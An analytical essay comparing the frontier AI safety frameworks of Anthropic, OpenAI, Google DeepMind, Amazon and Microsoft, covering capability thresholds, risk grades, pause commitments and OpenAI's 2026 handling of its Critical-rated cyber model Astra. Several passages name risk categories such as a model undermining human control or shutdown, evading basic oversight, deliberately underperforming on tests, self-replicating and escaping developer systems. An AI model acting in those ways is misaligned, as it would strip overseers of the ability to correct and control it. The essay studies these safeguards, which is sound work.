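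Amazon's wording is also more demanding than Google DeepMind's higher CCL. If a model did all the research but people still handled deployment, it would have automated the R&D pipeline, but on a literal reading it would not meet Amazon's test. It would also not meet the test if the models it built posed no severe risk. To apply the test, Amazon would have to judge the danger of systems that might not exist yet.

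More generously, the words about severe risk could be read as only explaining why Amazon cares about automation, not as adding a condition. Amazon gives some support for this reading in its introduction to the threshold, where it explains that automated research could accelerate the development of dangerous models. Even under this reading, the threshold would still require full automation.

Amazon's threshold is lower in one respect because it has no cost condition. A model that replaced researchers at enormous expense could cross it without reaching Google DeepMind's higher CCL of 2024. This matters little in practice, since such a model would probably have reached the lower CCL long before.

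Amazon's threshold for AI research is set at a higher level of capability than those of the three companies before it, and Amazon has no lower threshold in this domain. Google DeepMind warns that anyone with enough computing power and a model that can automate AI research could reach far more dangerous capabilities "in a short amount of time". A company that waits for full automation before it strengthens its safeguards may therefore have very little time left to do so.

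### What "critical" means at each company

Google DeepMind and Amazon use "critical" for the point at which a model may pose a severe risk without safeguards, while OpenAI and Microsoft use it for the top grade on a scale where "high" is already serious. The last column shows how each company would probably classify a model that gives someone with a general science education enough help to make and use a known biological weapon.

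| Company | Thresholds or grades, lowest first | Where "critical" sits | Help with a known weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked (since April 2026), critical | Threshold for severe risk | Critical |
| Amazon | Critical only | Threshold for severe risk | Critical |
| OpenAI | Low, medium, high, critical in 2023; High, Critical since 2025 | Top grade, above high | High |
| Microsoft | Low, medium, high, critical | Top grade, above high | High |

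OpenAI currently defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical capability as one that creates a qualitatively new threat "with no ready precedent". Most of what Google DeepMind and Amazon call critical is therefore closer to OpenAI's High.

*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on the 2024 text, described CCLs as Google DeepMind's parallel to OpenAI's risk scores. That is a fair description of the structure, since both companies assess one kind of capability at a time. But "critical" does not mark the same level of capability at every company. Amazon's critical threshold for cyber describes help for a moderately skilled person, which is well short of Critical, OpenAI's top grade. OpenAI also requires safeguards at High, a lower grade, so a reader who matched thresholds by name might wrongly think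 that OpenAI lets its models become much more dangerous than Amazon does before requiring safeguards. The same reader might take OpenAI's announcement that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to mean that Astra had reached only the level of Amazon's threshold.

Even within Amazon's framework, "critical" doesn't mark a consistent level of danger. The weapons and cyber thresholds are close to OpenAI's "high" grade, but the AI research threshold is close to OpenAI's "critical" grade, which in 2023 included a model that could conduct AI research entirely by itself.

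## Tracked capabilities and four risk grades at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI introduced a four-step risk scale in December 2023, with "critical" as the top grade. Fourteen months later, Microsoft adopted a scale with the same four names, along with OpenAI's distinction between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores.

### How OpenAI scored a model in 2023

OpenAI first chose four risk categories to track: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which included AI research and a model's ability to copy itself. OpenAI described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it planned a separate process to look for risks it had missed. Each category had its own definitions of low, medium, high and critical risk. OpenAI said its thresholds for medium risk and above were speculative and that it expected to refine them.

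The scoring had four steps:

1. OpenAI would test the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form it knew how to make. Testers would write prompts tailored to the harmful task and fine-tune versions of the model for it. The result was a pre-mitigation score in each category.
2. It would add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to trusted users.
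3. It would run the same evaluations on the protected model, again looking for the worst case. This gave the post-mitigation score.
4. It would enter both scores in a frequently updated summary called the Scorecard and apply the limits below.

| Score in any one category | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| High or critical before mitigation | OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model |
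| Critical before mitigation | OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model won't start tasks at that level of risk unless told to |
| High or critical after mitigation | No deployment |
| Critical after mitigation | No further development, except work that makes the model safer |

Low scores in other categories couldn't offset a critical score in cybersecurity. OpenAI would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

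OpenAI needed two scores because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The company therefore based security on the first score and release on the second.

OpenAI would grade a model high risk if it could find valuable flaws in well-protected software without human help. It would then tighten security, train the model to refuse such work, and test it again. If the protected model only saved professional hackers some time, its grade would drop to medium and OpenAI could deploy it. If testers easily got around the refusals, the grade would stay high, and OpenAI could keep developing the model but not deploy it.

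OpenAI noted that restricting deployment to trusted parties might also be an effective mitigation, so a very capable model could in principle get a medium post-mitigation score if only a few vetted organisations could use it.

### Microsoft's screen for general ability

Microsoft develops many models, most of them small or specialised. Its February 2025 framework therefore starts with a less demanding step, which Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment. OpenAI's scheme had no such step.

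In this step, Microsoft tests general abilities rather than weapons or hacking skills. Its benchmarks cover six areas, which are general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and planning, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft expects that a model will usually improve in these areas before it becomes dangerous. It uses only benchmarks it considers still hard, meaning that the best models typically score below 70 percent.

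Microsoft screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected to have them, and any model that used more than 10^26 operations in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. That many operations would take about 39 days on 30,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Microsoft acknowledged that training compute is an imperfect guide to ability and said it would revisit the figure.

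The screen took place during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. METR's template for smaller developers also begins with general benchmarks, so Microsoft may not have invented the two-stage design. But OpenAI's 2023 framework has no equivalent of the six areas, the 70 percent rule or the compute trigger.

Microsoft promised a second, deeper assessment of any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities", which a footnote defined as performance beyond the existing frontier. A model could qualify by making a significant jump in one general area or by beating the frontier in most of them. On a literal reading, a model that only matched the best existing models wouldn't qualify. If those models could already help a novice make a weapon, Microsoft's new model might be able to as well, yet the framework wouldn't require the deeper assessment.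 Microsoft could still have chosen to do one, and its drafters may not have intended this result.

### Microsoft's deeper assessment and its two scores

Microsoft's second stage, the deeper capability assessment, covers the tracked capabilities themselves. In 2025 these were CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft had no equivalent of OpenAI's persuasion category.

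Microsoft tests whether the model has a tracked capability at the high or critical level, and records any doubts about whether the test is valid. It also tries to bring out the model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. The effort should reflect the resources of the attackers Microsoft is worried about, so a test for state-backed hacking should involve more work than one for amateur fraud.

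Microsoft then carries out what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which covers factors outside the model. These include society's defences, possible safeguards in the surrounding system, and how much the model adds to tools that people already have. Microsoft counts open-weights models, which anyone can download, among those tools.

Microsoft uses the results to give each tracked capability a pre-mitigation score of low, medium, high or critical. It may deploy a model that scores low or medium. A model that scores high or critical needs further review and mitigation, and Microsoft then tests it again to make sure it scores low or medium. OpenAI set the same release limit in 2023, but Microsoft's executives also weigh a model's benefits before approving it.

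Microsoft also promises to pause development if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, but unlike OpenAI, it doesn't tie that pause to a critical score. Its threshold tables give the same instruction for high and critical models, "Further review and mitigations required". The only stated difference in treatment is that critical models need the strongest security. Microsoft therefore kept the critical grade but not its main use at OpenAI, which was to determine whether the company could keep building a model.

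The two companies' pre-mitigation scores also measure different things. OpenAI's described a model with no safeguards, used by someone trying to misuse it. Microsoft's can take possible system safeguards into account through the holistic assessment, even though it is supposed to be the score before mitigation. The definition of low risk for weapons has a similar problem. A model can qualify if it "does not respond to queries" about attacks with them, so one that has the knowledge to make a weapon but refuses to share it could be graded low.

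Microsoft's framework allows a model's safeguards to lower its pre-mitigation score. Testers may prevent this in practice, since their attempts to bring out the model's full ability should include getting past refusals. Like OpenAI, Microsoft uses the pre-mitigation score to decide how well to protect the weights. If safeguards have lowered that score, Microsoft may protect the model less well against a thief who could remove the safeguards.

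Microsoft's score for a model can also fall without any change in the model, because a rival's open-weights release reduces how much risk Microsoft's model adds. This is arguably reasonable, since withholding a second, equally capable model might prevent very little harm.

### The weapons scales

| Grade | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | No response, or only public information |
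| Medium | Meaningfully better help for an expert creating a known threat | Some help for an expert developing a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training | Meaningful uplift for an expert developing and delivering a novel threat, or for someone with a science or technical education and a known threat |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", gives anyone meaningfully better help with a known threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without human intervention | Meaningful uplift for an expert developing a "highly dangerous novel threat", or significantly lower barriers for a low-skilled person and a known threat |

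Both scales raise a model's grade if it can help less skilled people, or if it can help experts make something newer and more dangerous. In both the high and critical rows, each company lists the expert and the novel threat first, then the less skilled person. This shared order and the nearly identical phrase in the critical row make it very unlikely that the companies wrote their scales independently.

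Microsoft's version of the phrase is vaguer because it leaves out OpenAI's comparison with a CDC Class A agent. Microsoft's testers therefore have to decide how dangerous a new threat must be to qualify.

Microsoft loosened some of OpenAI's criteria and tightened others. OpenAI required a model to enable an expert's work on a novel threat, while Microsoft requires only that it give the expert meaningful uplift. But for a grade of high, Microsoft added a requirement that the model also help with delivering the weapon. Microsoft dropped OpenAI's last criterion for critical, which covered a model that can make a weapon with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. Such a model would probably still count as critical at Microsoft if low-skilled people could use it, but not if only experts had access to the equipment.

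Microsoft's framework does not credit OpenAI or its scale. Microsoft's staff could have found the wording in OpenAI's own document or through METR, which reprinted OpenAI's whole weapons scale in August 2024, but the scale almost certainly began with OpenAI.

### The cyber scales

The cyber scales are less alike. OpenAI mostly graded what a model could do by itself or how much it sped up professionals' work, while Microsoft mostly grades how much a model helps a person with a given level of skill.

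| Grade | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Useful only for tasks such as translation and data analysis | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | Makes operators more productive at key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time | Helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or spoofing by automating parts of the preparation |
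| High | Finds high-value exploits against "hardened targets" and shows that they work, without human help, or carries out an operation from a detailed strategy | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled person meaningful uplift with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Critical | Finds and builds working exploits of all severity levels in all software projects, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from a general goal | Gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to use new strategies against "hardened targets" |

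"Hardened targets" are systems deliberately made difficult to attack. Security specialists use the phrase often, so the clause around it is stronger evidence of reuse than the phrase alone. OpenAI described a model that could "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" against such targets, and Microsoft described one that lets an expert "develop and execute novel and effective strategies" against them. In each company's framework, the clause comes second in the critical row.

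Microsoft's definition of critical is easier to meet because a team of experts can do much of the work. OpenAI's 2023 definition required the model to plan and carry out the attack from a general goal. A model that greatly helped state hackers but couldn't run an operation alone might therefore be rated critical at Microsoft and only high, or even medium, at OpenAI.

Microsoft's scale also has a gap in the middle. A model that halved the time professionals needed for routine hacking would be medium at OpenAI. At Microsoft it would fit neither the medium grade, which covers low-skilled people and simple attacks, nor the critical grade's clause on experts, which requires new strategies against hardened targets. The line between high and critical is also unclear. Helping someone of low to medium skill attack critical infrastructure is high, while helping a low-skilled person exploit a major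 vulnerability is critical, although the second can be much less harmful.

Microsoft illustrates its high grade with "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains or developing complex malware". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit chain combines several flaws to get through successive layers of defence. OpenAI's 2023 scale mentions zero-days but not chains of them. Anthropic's policy is the more likely source, since it gives both examples in the same order when describing the cyber abilities the company will investigate. The May 2025 version of that policy came too late for Microsoft to have used it, but Anthropic first promised to investigate cyber operations in October 2024, most likely in the same words. If so, Microsoft took its examples from Anthropic and its grading scheme from OpenAI.

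Microsoft wrote most of its autonomy scale itself and based it on how long a task would take a person. Low covers software tasks of less than an hour, medium covers a few hours, and high covers several days of general work or the vast majority of coding at an expert's level. OpenAI had instead used example tasks, such as training a new model to improve its own coding tools. Microsoft's critical level covers full automation of AI research, as part of OpenAI's did. It leaves out the ability to escape from the developer's systems and the ability to survive and copy itself in the outside world, either of which was enough for a critical score at OpenAI.

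### Looking for a margin under "safety buffer"

Microsoft defines no margin under its "safety buffer" heading, though other parts of its framework come closer to providing one. The general-ability screen is meant to give early warning, and repeating tests every six months limits how long an improvement can go unnoticed. But Microsoft doesn't say how far below a high score a model must be to pass, or how much improvement it expects between tests. A fixed interval also protects poorly when progress is fast, because six months can bring a small improvement or a very large one.

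Microsoft's requirement that a model score low or medium doesn't create a buffer, because a model just short of high still counts as medium and Microsoft can release it. OpenAI's 2023 scheme came closer to providing one, though it didn't use the term. Its limits applied if OpenAI had reached a grade or was "forecasted to reach" it, so a convincing forecast could require action before any model failed a test. Microsoft didn't adopt that clause.

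### OpenAI removes half the scale

OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the change as a simplification to two thresholds, High and Critical, each linked to specific commitments. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, where its recent models had already reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

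Losing the low and medium grades had little direct effect on releases, because OpenAI's 2023 limits allowed it to deploy a model with either score. The distinction was still useful to outsiders, who could see a category move from low to medium and know that the next step up would have consequences.

Dropping the post-mitigation score was a larger change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the grade describes what a model can do, and it doesn't fall when OpenAI adds safeguards. The company decides separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It could therefore release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 while rating it Critical for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports. Under the 2023 scheme, the model would first have needed a score of medium with its safeguards in place.

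I think the new approach describes the situation more accurately, because refusing to hack doesn't make a model less able to hack. It also lets OpenAI consider evidence that repeating the capability tests would miss, such as how quickly OpenAI can detect misuse. But the old scheme required OpenAI to state its conclusion on a scale with published definitions, and "sufficiently" has no comparable definition.

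OpenAI also introduced five tests for deciding which capabilities to track. A capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and a realistic scenario must lead to harm on that scale. The harm must be impossible with older tools, and it must be either immediate or beyond repair. A capability that could cause severe harm but doesn't meet all five tests can become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. The first Research Categories were long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

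OpenAI says in its footnotes that Meta's recent framework partly informed these tests, and that OpenAI's new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Meta had published its framework only two months earlier, so OpenAI, which wrote one of the source frameworks, was already borrowing from a later one.

OpenAI also changed its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. It removed the part of High about experts and novel threats, and the part of Critical about helping anyone make a known threat. Microsoft still has close equivalents of both, so its weapons table is now closer to OpenAI's 2023 scale than OpenAI's current framework is.

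In cybersecurity, a model can now reach Critical by finding and exploiting flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", rather than in all software projects, as the 2023 wording had it. OpenAI reported that Astra built working exploit chains against a hardened browser and operating system in expert-led tests, and concluded from its overall investigation that the model met the threshold. Those results might not have met the 2023 wording, although the other way to reach Critical, carrying out new attack strategies from a general goal, has barely changed.

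OpenAI announced the latest rewrite of its safety framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but two weeks later it still graded Astra against the 2025 thresholds.

### Microsoft keeps the grades and adds to the list

Microsoft published its own revision ten months after OpenAI's. It kept all four risk grades, both scores and its three threshold tables, but changed much of the surrounding process, partly to match new laws.

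| | Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracked capabilities | Three, all with thresholds | Five, two without thresholds |
| Models it screens | Those it expects to have frontier capabilities, or that used more than 10^26 operations in pre-training | Those covered by frontier AI laws, and some heavily fine-tuned models |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Performance beyond the existing frontier | Not defined |
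| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to the deployed model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

Fine-tuning now triggers the screen when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into another company's model, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the trigger at about 3.3 × 10^24. This closes a possible gap, because a company can make a model much more capable without training it from scratch.

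Microsoft removed its footnote definition of frontier capabilities, so it can no longer cite that definition as a reason to skip the deeper assessment of a model that only equals its rivals. But readers now have no way to tell which results on the general benchmarks lead to that assessment.

The longer gap between deeper assessments could also matter because people often find better ways to use a model after its release, which can make it more dangerous even if the developer doesn't change it. Microsoft still repeats the general screen at least every six months to catch improvements from new tools and fine-tuning, which partly makes up for the longer gap.

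Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down, and harmful manipulation as the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically and at scale. Microsoft says it will assess its most advanced models for all five capabilities and grade each one from low to critical. It defines the grades in an appendix, but gives none for the two new capabilities and says only that it is researching evaluations and criteria for acceptable risk.

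Without definitions, testers have no agreed way to decide whether a model scores high for loss of control, and Microsoft's extra review and mitigations depend on that score. Microsoft can still study the risk and respond to what it finds. But "tracked" now covers both capabilities with thresholds and those that don't have them yet. OpenAI would call the second kind Research Categories, a more accurate name for work at that stage.

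OpenAI and Microsoft also differed on persuasion. OpenAI began grading it in 2023 but later left it to other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. Microsoft left it out at first, then added a related risk in 2026 without grading it.

### Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind began using the word "tracked" too. It added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below some of its Critical Capability Levels to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

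OpenAI and Microsoft use "tracked" for a risk area they watch, such as cybersecurity, which can have several thresholds. Google DeepMind uses it for one of the thresholds, so a model can reach a TCL but can't reach OpenAI's tracked category for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind has set two TCLs. A model reaches the weapons TCL if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The critical level above it covers the same people but requires additional expected harm on a severe scale. The second TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to understand and use the details of its own situation. A model reaches this level if Google DeepMind can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

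A TCL carries lighter requirements than a critical level. Google DeepMind must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and its governance staff must accept that risk before an external release. Only a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company recommends a security level for each critical level but not for the TCLs. For the stealth TCL, it will repeat the assessment periodically and consider high-risk internal uses as well as public releases.

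Google DeepMind's new tier resembles the lower grades that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI's medium grade triggered no extra safeguards, however, while a model at a TCL has to go through a risk review. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new levels an improvement but warned that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

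Google DeepMind knew of OpenAI's framework, since the first footnote of Version 3.1 links to OpenAI's announcement of its 2025 revision. But the footnote cites the announcement only as part of the general discussion of safety frameworks, not as the source of "tracked". The word is common, Microsoft had used it too, and Google DeepMind gave it a different meaning. Google DeepMind may have borrowed the term from OpenAI, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for Microsoft's weapons scale.

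## What each framework requires once a threshold is crossed

Each framework explains in a few sentences how the company must respond when one of its models reaches a threshold. The UK government describes an if-then commitment as including readiness to pause development or deployment if the promised mitigations aren't in place. Such a commitment has six parts, and a company can make each one firm or loose.

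| Part | Firm version | Loose version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A described ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen | "Significant" risk, with no definition |
| Evidence | Tests and pass marks chosen in advance | The company's overall judgment |
| Action | Named safeguards and a standard they must meet | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| Deadline | Before further training | Before public release |
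| Who decides | A board or an outside body | The executives who want to launch |
| If the action fails | Training and release both stop | Nothing stated |

Loose wording is sometimes sensible, because tests chosen two years ago may be too easy for today's models or miss a new danger. But it also makes it easier for a company close to a launch to decide it has kept its promise.

### Anthropic's original promise

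Anthropic's 2023 policy was fairly firm on most of these parts. Its AI Safety Levels defined both the trigger and the action, since a model with the dangerous abilities of a given level needed that level's safeguards. Anthropic promised to meet this requirement in training as well as deployment, so it would have had to pause work on a model if the safeguards weren't ready. That promise was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

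Anthropic's evidence was once more specific, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company chose its tests in advance, set aside 1 percent of compute for drawing out a model's full abilities, and left a sixfold buffer below the danger point. It also retested after every three months of improvements after the main training run.

Google DeepMind used the same two figures, six and three months, in its testing schedule eight months later. The first footnote of its framework cites Anthropic's policy, so the safety buffer very likely came from Anthropic.

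Anthropic dropped most of these details in October 2024. It replaced the preset tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks. It had also found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A model's ability to replicate autonomously now prompted further evaluation rather than automatically triggering stronger safeguards. But the company still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

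### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in February 2026, removed the general link between crossing a threshold and pausing. The current text, Version 3.4, lists four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ most for automated research. It recommends that the industry have a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't use or steal the model to cause catastrophe, as well as controls that would restrain a company's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It says it can't unilaterally guarantee safety at that level.

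Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

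- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

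Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. That may well be the most likely case, and it is the one that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the choice with the company.

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals,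 which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic made the change mainly because a unilateral pause could leave the least careful developers in the lead, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

One serious objection is that an unconditional promise is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. Another is that if every company makes its caution conditional on its rivals' caution, each can point to the others and none has to stop. A third is that it is hard to catch a company breaking a policy that consists largely of plans and reports, because the company could publish an honest account of an unacceptable risk and then carry on.

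However, the new arrangement gives Anthropic less reason to understate what its models can do. Under the old one, finding that a model had crossed a threshold might have meant a pause, whereas now the company can continue either way. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the board, employees and governments do with the reports.

In August 2026, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision that month to slow down, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two.

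### OpenAI's halt on development

OpenAI sets different requirements for its High and Critical thresholds. If a model reaches High, OpenAI can continue training it but must protect it from theft during development and may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

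The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Senior leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI wrote the halt clause before it had set the Critical standard, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue.

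OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, for two weeks on its latest models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in development over safety concerns and noted that the framework had committed it to pausing at Critical. However, OpenAI later said it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to secure its systems, so this commitment may not have been the main cause. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

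Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "specified" means. It had announced stricter controls along with the warning, so it could argue that it almost immediately met the condition for continuing. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had defined a Critical standard in its framework. The company was still drafting its new framework at the end of September, so it released its first Critical model before publishing the planned update.

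OpenAI estimated that the response's monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also extended its safeguards to more of the development process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research and internal use as well as public release.

### Google DeepMind's test of acceptable risk

Google DeepMind decides whether a model's risk is acceptable for "further development or deployment". For a model that reaches a critical level for misuse, such as help with weapons, the company has to meet two conditions:

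- Deployment safeguards must bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This applies only to external release.
- Security must reach the recommended level, or Google DeepMind must find another reason to judge it adequate. It can also accept the risk if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the dangers.

Under Google DeepMind's own rules, continuing to develop a model would be unacceptable if the company failed the security condition. This in effect requires a halt, but the company can avoid one by deciding that its existing security is good enough. It may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, which makes the required action hard to check in advance.

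The rules are stricter for models that can accelerate or automate AI research. Google DeepMind also requires acceptable deployment safeguards for high-risk internal use of these models, since they could do harm without being released to the public.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's less protected model, but it must first rigorously confirm that the model exists and publicly announce the change. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. When the clause appeared in April 2025, Fortune (2025) pointed out that it could apply even to a Critical model. The policy changes as a whole divided safety experts.

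Google DeepMind considers what its rivals do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own model would probably add little risk. It can also judge its security adequate if it matches the security other companies apply to comparable models.

This difference matters if several companies use the same rule. Two companies that each aim only to match the other can both settle at a low level of security and call it adequate. They can't both satisfy OpenAI's condition, because each would have to be more protective than the other. OpenAI's clause is therefore less likely to start a race to the bottom, though it still depends on OpenAI's judgment of a rival's safeguards.

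Neither Amazon nor Microsoft copied OpenAI's clause. Microsoft does consider other companies' open-weights models, but it does so earlier, when it grades the risk.

### What Amazon and Microsoft promise

| Part | Amazon | Microsoft, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The model meets a Critical Capability Threshold | The model scores high or critical |
| Evidence | Benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and uplift studies | Capability tests and factors outside the model |
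| Action | Safety and security measures, then a test of whether they work | Stronger security, and safeguards that bring the score down to low or medium |
| Deadline | Before public release | Before release |
| Who decides | Senior leadership | Executive Officers for AI governance, or their delegates |
| If the action fails | No release until Amazon adds appropriate safeguards | Pause in development and deployment |

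If its safeguards can't adequately reduce a model's risk, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found and applied better ones. The team that tests the model reports any crossed threshold to the senior vice president responsible for developing it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision", and Amazon gives no outside body a veto.

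Amazon's framework restricts only public release and doesn't commit the company to stopping development, although Amazon presents it as consistent with the Seoul commitments, which extend to halting development in extreme cases. This gap matters most for AI research, because a model that could replace Amazon's researchers might be most dangerous inside the company, where it could build more capable successors. OpenAI would class fully automated AI research as Critical and halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

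Microsoft goes further than Amazon by promising to pause development as well as deployment. A model that scored high but below critical could still trigger the pause.

Before a release, Microsoft's Executive Officers receive a written case that the model now poses low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk, and that customers can use it securely. The case has to make all three points, so under the written rules great benefits can't make up for a high risk score. But the same executives judge whether the risk score is right, and Microsoft doesn't explain how they should weigh commercial or social benefits against a small chance of mass casualties.

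### An example: help with a known biological weapon

Suppose a company has just trained a model and tests it with biology undergraduates. Most of them can complete a harmless simulation of making and spreading a known pathogen when they use the model, but almost all fail with a search engine and older tools. Suppose too that no comparable model is available elsewhere, and that the result crosses all five companies' thresholds, reaching the high level but not the critical one at OpenAI and Microsoft.

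| Company | Before release | If the safeguards don't work | After release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its current ones | No automatic delay; executives decide and must explain the risk | Maintain the protections and report significant departures |
| OpenAI | Meet the High standard for security and for safeguards against misuse | No release; development can continue | Review the safeguards if evidence suggests they are failing |
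| Google DeepMind | Make a safety case, reach an acceptable remaining risk and have adequate security | No external release; development can continue if security is adequate | Monitor use and reassess later versions that are materially more capable |
| Amazon | Apply safeguards, test them and get senior leaders' approval | No public release | Fix reported jailbreaks quickly and retest before major updates |
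| Microsoft | Strengthen security, reduce the score to low or medium and get executive approval | No release; development pauses too | Monitor for abuse and reassess if the risk profile changes materially |

All five companies can release a model that crosses a threshold if its safeguards work. Users may not notice much difference between the companies, since each would probably train its model to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to catch what gets through.

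The policies would require different responses if, two weeks before launch, testers found a prompt that reliably got past the safeguards. Microsoft would have the strictest duty, because it would have to pause both development and release if it couldn't fix the problem. OpenAI and Amazon would have to delay the launch but could keep training. Google DeepMind would also have to delay the launch but could keep training if the weights were secure enough, and its staff could continue to use the model internally.

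If Anthropic launched a model with weaker protections than it has now, it would depart from its stated plan, but the policy wouldn't require a delay. The two delay rules cover only highly capable models, and a model doesn't count as highly capable just because it can help a novice with a known weapon. Anthropic must track and report any noteworthy departure from safeguards it has described in a Risk Report. It says it would strongly consider delaying the launch, whereas its 2025 policy would have required it to.

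Theft of a model's weights is a separate danger that exists even before release. OpenAI requires security that meets its High standard during development, and Microsoft requires protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Amazon promises security measures but sets no specific standard for them.

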